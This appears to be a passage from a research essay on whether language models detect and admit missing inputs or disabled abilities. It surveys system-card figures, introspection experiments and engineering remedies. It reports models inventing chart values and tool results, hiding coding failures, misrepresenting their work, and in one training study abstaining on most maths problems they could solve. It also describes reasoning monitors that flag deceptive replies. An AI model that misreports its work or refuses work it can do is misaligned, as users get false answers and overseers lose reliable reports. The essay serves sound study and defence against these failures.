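The improvement on missing images did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, again in their reasoning versions:

| Share of replies classified as deceptive | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browser | 9.4% | 9.1% |
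| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Typical user conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

When a strict format allows only an integer as the answer and the chart is missing, the model has to either break the format or make up a number. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. Similarly, in Moon's experiments, small models abstained far more often once the prompt listed "I abstain" as a permitted reply. Strict formats are common when one program passes a model's answer to another, and this failure is especially hard to catch there.

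The format explains only part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 also did worse with a lenient format. Deception in typical conversations, however, fell by almost 80%. A model can therefore deceive less on average in ordinary use while getting worse at reporting a rare fault.

For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent user conversations, had the new model write the last reply again, and used automatic labels to estimate how often it would deceive users. The card also reports that, on health questions, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used the same approach and found that some rates were higher and others lower than for GPT-5.4. Invented facts seemed to increase, although OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had produced false alarms.

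OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again includes a direct test of a missing tool. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the final reply fails to mention this. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

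These ratios show a clear improvement but not how often either model fails. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent such replies, so users of those products may see fewer failures than the tests found.

The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on the broken search tool and on "blocker deception". Blocker deception appears again in the newest card, OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Owen's *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (2026) relays a news report that OpenAI found in tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline doesn't name the model it was compared with. If that model was GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra has lost part of September's improvement.

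Training can evidently make a model report a missing input. But this behaviour can weaken in the model's next version, so developers need to test each new version for it directly.

### Missing context and invented tool results

Anthropic tests for similar failures, which it calls "input hallucination". Its system cards have covered them since Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The tests include missing tools, such as when a user asks for a web search and the model has no search function, and missing context, such as when a user refers to a document that isn't in the conversation.

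In mid-2026, users also reported that models had invented tool results after the software cancelled some of the calls made at the same time. This differs from a tool returning an error message because the other calls may have returned normal results, so only some results are missing. These reports show that models invent results in everyday use, but they can't show how often.

### Is it deception?

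OpenAI classifies these failures as "deception", which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The word fits some cases well, such as when a browser returns an error and the model claims to have found information online, even though the error message is in the transcript. It also fits when a model notes in its written reasoning that a chart is missing but gives a number in its reply anyway.

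According to OpenAI, the missing-image test measures whether the model attempts an answer. A model that never detected that the chart was missing would therefore get the same score as one that detected this and concealed it. OpenAI describes one kind of failure in its coding test as arguably benign. When a task didn't match the supplied code, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch, which is a genuine attempt at the task.

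Asadi and colleagues describe mirages as a "false epistemic frame", meaning that the model treats the conversation as one that includes an image and bases everything else on that assumption. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a situation it has otherwise got right. A mirage can still lead to a correct answer, for instance when the question gives the answer away. In their examples, the model's written reasoning describes the non-existent image as it would a real one. If that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, the answer did not conceal any knowledge that the image was missing.

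A simpler account is that the model accepts the assumptions in a request, as people often do. If a colleague mentions that she has to collect her son from school, a listener who didn't know she had a son will usually accept that he exists. A question about "this X-ray" similarly implies that there is an X-ray. This would explain why mirages became more common when the prompt mentioned an attachment or visual evidence, since either mention strengthens the implication.

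But people accept such assumptions mostly when they can't easily check them. Someone who receives an email about an attached photograph, and finds no photograph, will usually write back. So this account explains why the model goes along with the question, but not why it doesn't point out that the image is missing. The arguments about training help explain this, because a model that has rarely seen a question without its image has had little opportunity to learn to object.

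For missing images, the last two accounts fit the evidence better than deception does. On those accounts, the resemblance to Anton's syndrome also looks superficial, since these models have lost no ability and can often describe an image when they receive one. For broken tools, the explanation may vary from case to case, and the best place to look for it is the model's written reasoning. A reply that contradicts the reasoning is evidence of deception. If the same invented result appears in both, confabulation is more likely.

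The choice of term affects which remedy seems appropriate. OpenAI uses a second model to read its models' reasoning and flag deceptive replies. This can catch a reply that hides the fact that a chart is missing when the reasoning mentions it. It is less likely to catch a reply when the reasoning describes an imaginary chart from the first line, unless the second model can also check whether there was a chart.

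## Tests of whether a model can detect its own impairment

Unlike a missing chart, a disabled component leaves no sign in the prompt, so the model would have to detect the fault from its own internal activity.

A model can doubt its answer without detecting that it is impaired. In the contract example, the damaged model might express its lower confidence by replying "probably London", but a badly written contract could make it just as unsure. For the model to reply "I can't retrieve the city from the document", some process in it has to register that retrieval isn't working normally. That signal then has to affect the words the model produces, and either step can fail without the other.

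### Injecting a concept

Most recent tests build on a method that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). It doesn't damage the model. It adds something with a known meaning and checks whether the model reports it:

1. Researchers prompt the model with "Tell me about bread" and record its internal state just before it replies. They subtract its average state for other words, which leaves a direction that stands for bread.
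2. In a new conversation, they explain that they can inject "thoughts" into the model, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Meanwhile, they steer the model by adding this direction at one layer, at a chosen strength.
4. They run control trials with the same prompt and no injection.

A trial counts as a success if the model coherently claims to detect an injected thought and names the right concept. The model must make the claim before it mentions the concept, because a model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread and could infer the injection from its own words.

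Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models made no false claims. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine models tested, all now more than a year old. Among the others, more capable models weren't consistently better.

The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey left it out and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injection. A user whose model has a hidden fault wouldn't know to provide such an explanation.

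### What the model detects

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected 4% to 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 4% to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 and 50 control trials. Both were much worse at naming the concept, with at most 14% and 13% correct. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time.

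Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. A damaged model with the same limitation might correctly report a problem but make up an answer about which ability it had lost.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Like the mechanism for abstaining in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this one has a default that other features can suppress. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" when nothing is unusual. An injection activates many weak "evidence" features, each sensitive to disturbances in a particular direction, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to as low as 10.1%.

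A model can also detect an injection and still answer that there was none. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction behind refusals from Gemma's activity, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. But post-training also seems to make detection possible, because before it Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

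In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between internal signals and answers in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model usually denied the earlier injection, even though its middle layers contained clear signs of it. These signs weakened in the final layers. Adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

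### Detection or a tendency to say yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions that the models normally answer with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did shift towards "yes" in general, including on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this shift fully explained the result.

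Qwen3-235B falls in between. At one setting, an injection led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias explains only part of the effect at that layer. At many other layers, it was just as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes one way to reduce the problem, which is to ask the model which of several sentences the injection affected instead of whether an injection occurred.

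Singh and colleagues also object that the models may only have a general anomaly detector. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change can still count as introspection if the report depends on the change and doesn't merely translate it into an answer. An anomaly detector would be useful to a damaged model whether or not it counts as introspection, but it couldn't support a reliable admission of inability if it reacted the same way to an odd prompt and a broken component.

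### Something added and something missing

Injecting a concept adds to a model's internal state, while disabling a component removes a contribution c from it, which is arithmetically the same as adding −c. Some results suggest that a detector for additions could also respond to removals. Lindsey found that, at a suitable strength, models detected the subtraction of a concept's direction about as often as its addition. The gates in Gemma also respond to pushes in opposite directions.

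But those pushes were unrelated to the conversation, and many disturbances go undetected. Pushes in random directions had to be much stronger than pushes in concept directions before Opus 4.1 reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. A removal can be even harder to detect, because it may leave the model in a state that would be normal for another prompt. Without the head that copies the city, the model's state might resemble its state for a contract that names no city.

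To recognise this as a fault, the model would have to expect the city to arrive, just as a patient in Heilman's theory has to expect a movement in order to notice the paralysis. Detecting injected concepts therefore doesn't show that a model can detect a lost ability.

### Asking altered models whether anything is wrong

Two studies come closer to a test of impairment. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. The method can zero the activity, scale it, add noise to it or replace it with other activity. Ferrara also ran "sham" trials, asking the same questions with nothing altered.

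Ferrara used a score called AUROC to measure how well the answers separated altered trials from sham trials. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was 0.5007, and none of the eight models did better than chance.

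However, a simple classifier could recognise altered trials from the internal activity of the two models Ferrara examined most closely, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report such changes classified 200 new trials without error. The ordinary version always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower when its activity had been altered (AUROC 0.647). A fault might therefore lower a model's stated confidence even when the model doesn't report the fault.

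*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour and could still be detected inside the model, which could learn to name it without error. But without that training, the model reported the state more often than in control trials in only one comparison, by 2.2 percentage points.

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, degraded four models by quantizing them from 16 bits to 8 or 4. They asked each model whether it had been modified, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had. The 8-bit models answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit models answered differently, but not consistently across quantization methods. Letting a model see one of its own earlier answers didn't help.

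Here too, classifiers could detect the change from internal activity, with nearly 100% accuracy in the early layers. Izawa and colleagues trained a small add-on to report the number of bits, and it was soon always right for the quantization method used in training. With other methods, it reported 8-bit models as 16-bit. It had apparently learned to recognise only the traces of the method it was trained on. A model trained to report one kind of damage might miss another in the same way.

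The study is a limited test of whether models can detect their own impairment, because most of the 8-bit models had lost almost no ability. The 4-bit models are more informative. One version of Qwen3-32B lost 43 of its 69 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But the main results average it with less impaired versions, so they don't show how a badly impaired model answered.

### Predicting success before a task

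A model could also show that it had detected a lost ability by predicting that it would fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

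In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. A model should accept when its chance of success is above 50%, as with a penalty of 1 point in the scoring argument. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after seeing its failures, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model continued to predict a success rate above 50%.

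Damage could make this worse. Suppose a fault cuts a model's chance of success from 80% to 30%, but its estimate stays at 80%. By that estimate, it would earn an average of 80 − 20 = 60 cents per contract, but it actually loses an average of 70 − 30 = 40 cents. Feedback could eventually make the model more cautious, but it would be learning from visible failures rather than detecting the fault.

Working on a task didn't reliably correct the estimates either. In a third experiment, ten models updated their estimates after every step of longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

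*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, ICLR 2026) tests models with games instead of asking how confident they are, because stated confidence may not reflect what guides their choices. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a simulated teammate does on 50 questions, then either answers a new question itself or passes it to the teammate. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong. The models did this to some extent, but the correlations between their choices and their ability to answer were at most about 0.3 to 0.5 after controlling for visible signs of a question's difficulty. The models also relied heavily on those signs, sometimes instead of any internal signal.

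In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model must predict what it would have answered. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this on both question sets in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that even the most capable models it tested did poorly at predicting features of their own replies, such as whether they would refuse.

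### Predictions that damage would not change

A model can predict its success fairly well without examining itself. Its training text contains many descriptions of what language models do well and badly. It could learn from these that models like it usually write short programs correctly and often fail at long ones, and then predict its success on each task from the task's description.

A model's prediction of its own success depends on the task and on what the model has learned about language models in general, not on whether its components are working. If researchers disabled the heads it needs for retrieval, it would still predict that it could find a city in a contract, much as some patients with dementia judge their memory by how it used to be. Accurate predictions from an intact model are therefore weak evidence that it would detect damage.

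*Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), tries to rule out general knowledge by defining introspection as access to facts about oneself that don't follow from the training data alone. Their test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's, though it did poorly on long outputs such as stories.

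Even this kind of self-knowledge might not reveal a fault. If a model predicts its answer by partly working it out, it uses the same damaged components to make the prediction. The model with the contract would correctly predict that it will answer "London", but have no indication that the answer is wrong.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have removed an ability a language model had demonstrated, asked the model whether anything was wrong, and included the controls needed to interpret its answer. Ferrara's study has many of these controls, but its main result combines alterations of many strengths and doesn't isolate the loss of a particular ability. Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions but assessed them only with a language test. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* asked damaged models whether they knew Cinderella, but rejected the lesions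 that made them answer "no".

A suitable experiment could use retrieval from documents, with mental arithmetic for comparison:

1. Select questions of both kinds that the intact model reliably answers correctly.
2. Prepare three versions of the model: one without its retrieval heads, one without randomly chosen heads that cause a similar amount of general damage, and one with nothing removed.
3. Ask each version to predict its score on both kinds of question and to report anything wrong.
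4. Give it the questions, without mentioning a possible fault, and record whether it volunteers one.
5. Show it its answers, then the correct ones, and ask again after each.

The predictions would help distinguish between several explanations, as these invented results show:

| Model | Actual retrieval score | Predicted retrieval score | Predicted arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 90% | 90% |
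| Damaged, registers nothing | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Damaged, registers a general disturbance | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Damaged, registers the lost ability | 30% | 40% | 90% |

Only the last row would support a specific admission of inability. The version with random damage would show whether any serious disturbance lowers the predicted retrieval score.

When questioned after a failure, a model might recognise the failure from its answers. Similarly, Izawa and colleagues note that some patients regain awareness of their paralysis after watching a video of themselves. To test for this, researchers should give the same answers to an intact copy of the model. If the copy finds the errors just as often, the damaged model's report is probably based on reading the text. Such a report could still be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model had detected the fault internally.

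A damaged model might also fail to report its lost ability because the lesion disrupted its capacity to report anything unusual. Researchers could check this by injecting a concept into both the intact and the damaged model. If only the intact model reports the injection, the damaged model's failure to report its lost ability is weak evidence of whether it had a monitor before the damage.

The experiment would also need many more trials with intact models than most of these studies used. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations involve a fault, and a model reports 20% of faults. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would report two real faults and about 300 that don't exist. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a false alarm.

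## Engineering: making a lost ability visible

Nobody has shown that a language model can reliably detect when it has lost an ability, so engineers who want the loss to be visible have to design for it. Other branches of engineering have done this for decades and have precise terms for the ways a machine can fail.

### Words for kinds of failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate a fault from an error and a failure. A fault is a cause, such as a broken wire. An error is the wrong internal state that results, and a failure occurs when the error reaches the user. The contract example shows how their terms apply to a language model that can't retrieve the city:

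| Term | Meaning | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | The output stops or freezes | The reply breaks off |
| Fail-silent | A kind of fail-stop with no output at all | A blank reply |
| Fail-safe | Any failure does only minor harm | "I can't retrieve that part of the contract." |
| Unsignalled failure | The output is wrong and no warning appears | "The courts of London will hear any dispute." |

Strictly, "fail-safe" means only that a failure does limited harm. A blank reply could qualify, even though it doesn't tell the user what went wrong, so here the term describes a failure that is both harmless and visible. Avižienis and colleagues add that the mechanism that detects failures can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss.

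### The warning flag on an aircraft instrument

In cloud, a pilot can't see the horizon and relies on an attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banking, climbing or descending. In many small aircraft, a vacuum pump spins the indicator's gyroscope. According to the FAA's *Attitude Indicator* (2003), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the gyroscope fails slowly when the pump stops, so the failure is hard to recognise. Some pilots follow the false reading and lose control.

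Some instruments therefore have a flag that appears when the power fails. Usually, power holds the flag out of sight and a spring brings it into view when the power stops, because a flag that needed the same power to appear couldn't warn of a power failure. The instrument has to keep producing the signal for "working", and any interruption, including a break in the flag's own circuit, shows as "not working".

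A language model, by contrast, normally produces fluent text even when one of its abilities is disabled. The text includes an admission of inability only if the parts of the model that still work generate one.

The flag's usefulness depends on what it measures. A US rule for airliners, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Instruments using a power supply*, requires a power warning that measures power at or near the point where it enters the instrument. A sensor at the generator would miss a broken cable. But a gyroscope can also fail while it has power. *Instrument Flight* (2000), a US Navy training manual, warns that an indicator can give false readings with no flag showing, because the flag covers only electrical power and a few internal checks. The FAA recommends a flag that monitors the gyroscope's speed as well as its power, which is closer to what the pilot needs to know.

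It also calls for the backup instrument to have its own power source. If one pump drives both indicators, a pump failure affects both, and they may show the same false reading. Avižienis and colleagues call this a common-mode failure. A single fault in a language model could likewise disable both an ability and any monitor meant to reveal its loss.

### Abstention as the default

The circuit that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the flag. Its "can't answer" features are active in a chat unless known-answer features suppress them. If a fault left the model unable to recognize a famous name, the suppression should stop and the model should decline to answer.

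But this default depends only on whether the model recognizes the name. It helps prevent made-up answers when the name is unfamiliar or the model has lost the ability to recognize it, and fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing, as with Karpathy's papers.

A safer design would suppress the apology only when the model retrieves the fact. In the earlier basketball scheme, "Sorry" had a logit of 9, and a familiar name subtracted 8. If only successful retrieval of the sport could subtract the 8, a model that lost the retrieval would have "Sorry" at 9 and "baseball" at 3, and the apology would get 99.6% of the probability.

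This design also has limits. Retrieving a wrong fact might suppress the apology just as retrieving the right one does, and a problem that takes many steps has no single moment of retrieval. The default apology also depends on its own components, so a fault that removed both the fact and the "can't answer" features would leave nothing to produce it.

### Training a model to fall back

*R-Tuning* (2023) was an early attempt to train models directly to decline questions they can't answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers find the questions that a model gets wrong, then train it to answer those with "I don't know". In the *R-Tuning* experiments, on LLaMA models with up to 13 billion weights, the trained models were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything.

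However, the refusals can spread to many questions the model could answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained a model this way on factual questions. They sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question unknown if none was correct. Before the training, the model had solved 83.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Afterwards, it abstained on 91.3% of them.

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model tries each question several times, and training makes the better-scored replies more likely. Wei and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule from the theory section with a penalty of 1. Each reply's push depends on how it compares with the other replies to the same question:

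advantage = (score of the reply − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model answers a question correctly twice, wrongly five times and abstains once. The average score is (2 − 5) ÷ 8 = −0.375, so the abstention, which scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.375 and the abstention becomes less likely. Abstention therefore becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. When the researchers scored abstentions the same as wrong answers, abstention almost disappeared.

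On CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, the three-way score cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. On the maths problems, the method led to abstention only 2.7% of the time.

Developers can adjust a model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers on CRAG fell further, to 15.8%, but abstentions rose from 24.0% to 33.7% and right answers fell to about 50%.

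### When training collapses into permanent refusal

Rewarding a model for abstaining can also make it abstain too often. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for success, 0 for an error and a value c between the two for a safe fallback, such as abstaining or undoing a change to a database. With c = 0.4 and a standard training method, a small Qwen3 model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

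The cause is that the training signal shrinks as one outcome takes over. A model that falls back 99% of the time rarely produces anything else to learn from, so it gets only a weak push to try again. Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with

objective = (1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. With c = 0.4, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% and lowering the chance of the fallback by the same amount adds only 0.006 to the average reward but about 0.42 to the new objective. With this objective, the same small model learned to solve 21% of the training problems and abstain on 58%.

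They trained a larger Qwen3 model, with 4 billion weights, to follow prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It made fewer errors mainly by declining to answer. If it always answered at the boldest setting, its success rate was 20.9% there and 17.8% at the most cautious setting, where it declined 73.3% of the time. A third of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were still wrong.

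Caution can also improve performance. In the game Minesweeper, where opening a mined square ends the game, a model trained only to win became reckless towards the end, when it had little to lose. Another copy, trained with a fallback reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing, won 77.4% of its games and hit mines in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for the first model.

Some of the trained model's reasoning resembles an admission of inability. On one geometry problem, it wrote that it might need "specific theorems that I'm not currently recalling", and abstained. But it learned to abstain on problems that the intact model tends to get wrong. If researchers removed its memory of a theorem it normally uses easily, it might recognize the gap and abstain, or it might invent a substitute. Working through the problem could help, since a made-up theorem may lead to a visible contradiction.

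A more direct approach would be to include damage in the training. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) already trains models while randomly zeroing blocks of their computation, with a new pattern for each text. The goal is to keep the models working despite the faults. A developer could combine such faults with a fallback reward, so that the model learned to compensate when it could and to report a problem when it couldn't. The training would also have to reward the report more than a plain "I don't know", because both get the same score under the three-way scheme.

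### Selective answering

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use software to withhold the model's less certain answers, which is called selective answering. The software needs a confidence score for each answer and a cutoff below which it shows a notice instead. "Coverage" is the share of questions that still get an answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 38 of 40 right when its confidence is very high, 24 of 30 when it is high, 10 of 20 when it is medium, and 2 of 10 when it is low.

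| Answers shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Error rate among answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26 | 26% | 0 |
| Medium confidence and above | 90% | 18 | 20% | 2 |
| High confidence and above | 70% | 8 | 11% | 12 |
| Very high confidence only | 40% | 2 | 5% | 36 |

The strictest cutoff prevents 24 wrong answers but also withholds 36 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

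Now suppose a fault makes the model fail on 20 of the 40 questions in the top group, and that 19 of the other 20 answers are right. If the model's confidence stays the same, the software still shows all 40 answers at the strictest cutoff, but 21 of them are wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to 53% while coverage stays at 40%. If the fault also lowers confidence in the affected answers, the software withholds them. The error rate then stays at 5%, and coverage halves from 40% to 20%. An operator could therefore treat a sudden fall in coverage as a sign of a fault, even if no reply mentions one.

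Conformal abstention is a way to choose the cutoff with a statistical guarantee. The developer takes n test questions with known answers and picks a cutoff at which

(wrong answers shown + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 199 test questions and a limit of 5%, the software may give at most nine wrong answers in the test. On average, it will then answer no more than 5% of new questions wrongly, provided that the new questions and the model's behaviour resemble those in the test. The limit applies to all questions, including those the software declines to answer, so the error rate among the answers shown can be higher. If the model is damaged after the test, this guarantee no longer applies, because the developer set the cutoff for the undamaged model. The developer can reset the cutoff after a known change, such as compression, but won't know to reset it after an unnoticed fault.

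### Repeated samples and internal monitors

Semantic entropy provides one possible confidence score. The software asks the model the same question several times with some randomness, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

entropy = −sum of (share of each group × log of that share)

The result is 0 when all answers agree and rises as they spread out. Here are ten replies to the contract question in three invented cases:

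| Model | Lisbon | London | Madrid | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged, no strong second guess | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.03 |
| Damaged, strong second guess | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The score detects the second case but not the third, because all ten replies come from the same damaged model and can share the same error.

Nguyen and colleagues compared how well semantic entropy and monitors that read a model's internal activity tell answerable from unanswerable questions. Averaged over their ten models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor called HaMI, which reads whole internal states, scored 0.84, and their own classifier, which reads the components of the Commit-Abstain Circuit, scored 0.86. This is a hard test for semantic entropy, which researchers designed to catch arbitrary wrong answers, because a model can answer an unanswerable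 question consistently. But a damaged model can be just as consistent, so the same weakness could matter when detecting a lost ability.

A fault in the model can also impair internal monitors. When the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, the models' own margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The classifier takes some of its input from the same components, so a fault there would feed it zeros or noise, and nobody has tested how this would affect it. It might help to read other parts of the model as well, or to add an alarm for internal activity outside the normal range, although the alarm could miss a removal that leaves activity that looks normal for some other prompt.

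Repetition is better at detecting brief faults than lasting ones. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, study hardware errors in which a stray particle flips a bit in a number while a model is running. They suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results. A random flip is unlikely to affect both runs in the same way, but a missing attention head would.

### Checks outside the model

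Ordinary software can do some of this checking without relying on the model's judgment. If a user's message refers to an attachment, the software can confirm that one arrived and stop the request if it didn't. As with the power sensor, the check belongs as close as possible to the model's input, because an upload record could still list an attachment after the file had been lost. In the mirage experiments, a line falsely stating that there was one attachment made models more likely to describe a non-existent image.

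Software should turn a tool's quiet failures into explicit errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call fail in each run. Loud failures produced an error message, such as a timeout. Quiet failures returned a plausible but false result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a false result. They also did so in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault, although the test environments produced some real errors. An instruction to check every result made no difference in the two models that received it. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Another model judged whether each agent had noticed a problem, and it agreed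 with a human on 86% of the 92 runs that both labelled.

A program between the tool and the model could compare totals, units and dates with expected values and return an error if they don't fit. It would miss some false values, because a price that is wrong by 20% may still be plausible. Checking against a second data source would catch more, as long as the two sources don't draw on the same database.

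Engineers can also check the model itself. A fingerprint of the weight file shows whether the weights are the ones the developer tested. Huang and colleagues propose checksums that confirm the arithmetic in the most vulnerable layers. These methods can catch corrupted files and hardware errors but not an ability the developer lost before release, because the file would still match the tested version and the arithmetic would still be correct.

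Test questions with known answers can catch that loss too. For retrieval, the software could regularly send the model a short contract with an invented city and ask which courts have jurisdiction. The city should change each time so that the model can't answer from memory. This applies the flag principle to an ability, since the system counts as working only while it keeps passing the test.

Suppose the model normally gets 95% of such questions right and a fault reduces this to 30%. If the software asks five new questions every hour and raises an alarm when at least two answers are wrong, it will catch the fault in about 97% of batches. An intact model will trigger a false alarm in 2.3% of batches, or roughly once every two days. If the software alerts people only when a second batch of five also has at least two wrong answers, false alarms drop to about one in 80 days, and each hourly check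 still catches 94% of faults. The test covers only the abilities that somebody thought to include, and users get no warning between tests.

Software can check a single reply by running the question again without the contract and comparing the outputs. If the model is still just as likely to answer "London", the contract probably had no effect. That doesn't always indicate a fault, because the question itself can give the answer away, as many image questions do. Changing the input is more informative. If the software replaces Lisbon with Oslo in the contract and the answer doesn't change, the model isn't using that part of the document. Neither check depends on the model's confidence or its ability to notice a fault, but neither works if the file never reaches the software, because there is nothing to remove or change.

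### Ablation as an acceptance test

An acceptance test is one that a product must pass before release. For a lost ability, the obvious test is to remove the ability on purpose and see whether the system reports it. The score would be

admission rate = failures in which the system reports what is missing ÷ all failures caused by the removal

To find the failures, testers first select questions that the intact model answers correctly. They then disable the ability, ask again and read the full replies. Here is an invented result for 200 questions about documents:

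| Reply after the removal | Number |
|---|---|
| Still correct | 60 |
| Confabulated answer | 90 |
| Garbled text | 16 |
| "I don't know" | 20 |
| Reports that it can't retrieve the passage | 14 |

The model failed on 140 questions and admitted it could not answer 14 of them, an admission rate of 10%. In another 36 cases, the user could see that something was wrong or that no answer was available. Reporting these cases separately from admissions would show whether damage leads to silence, nonsense or believable errors. A warning from the surrounding software should count as an admission too, since users depend on the whole system.

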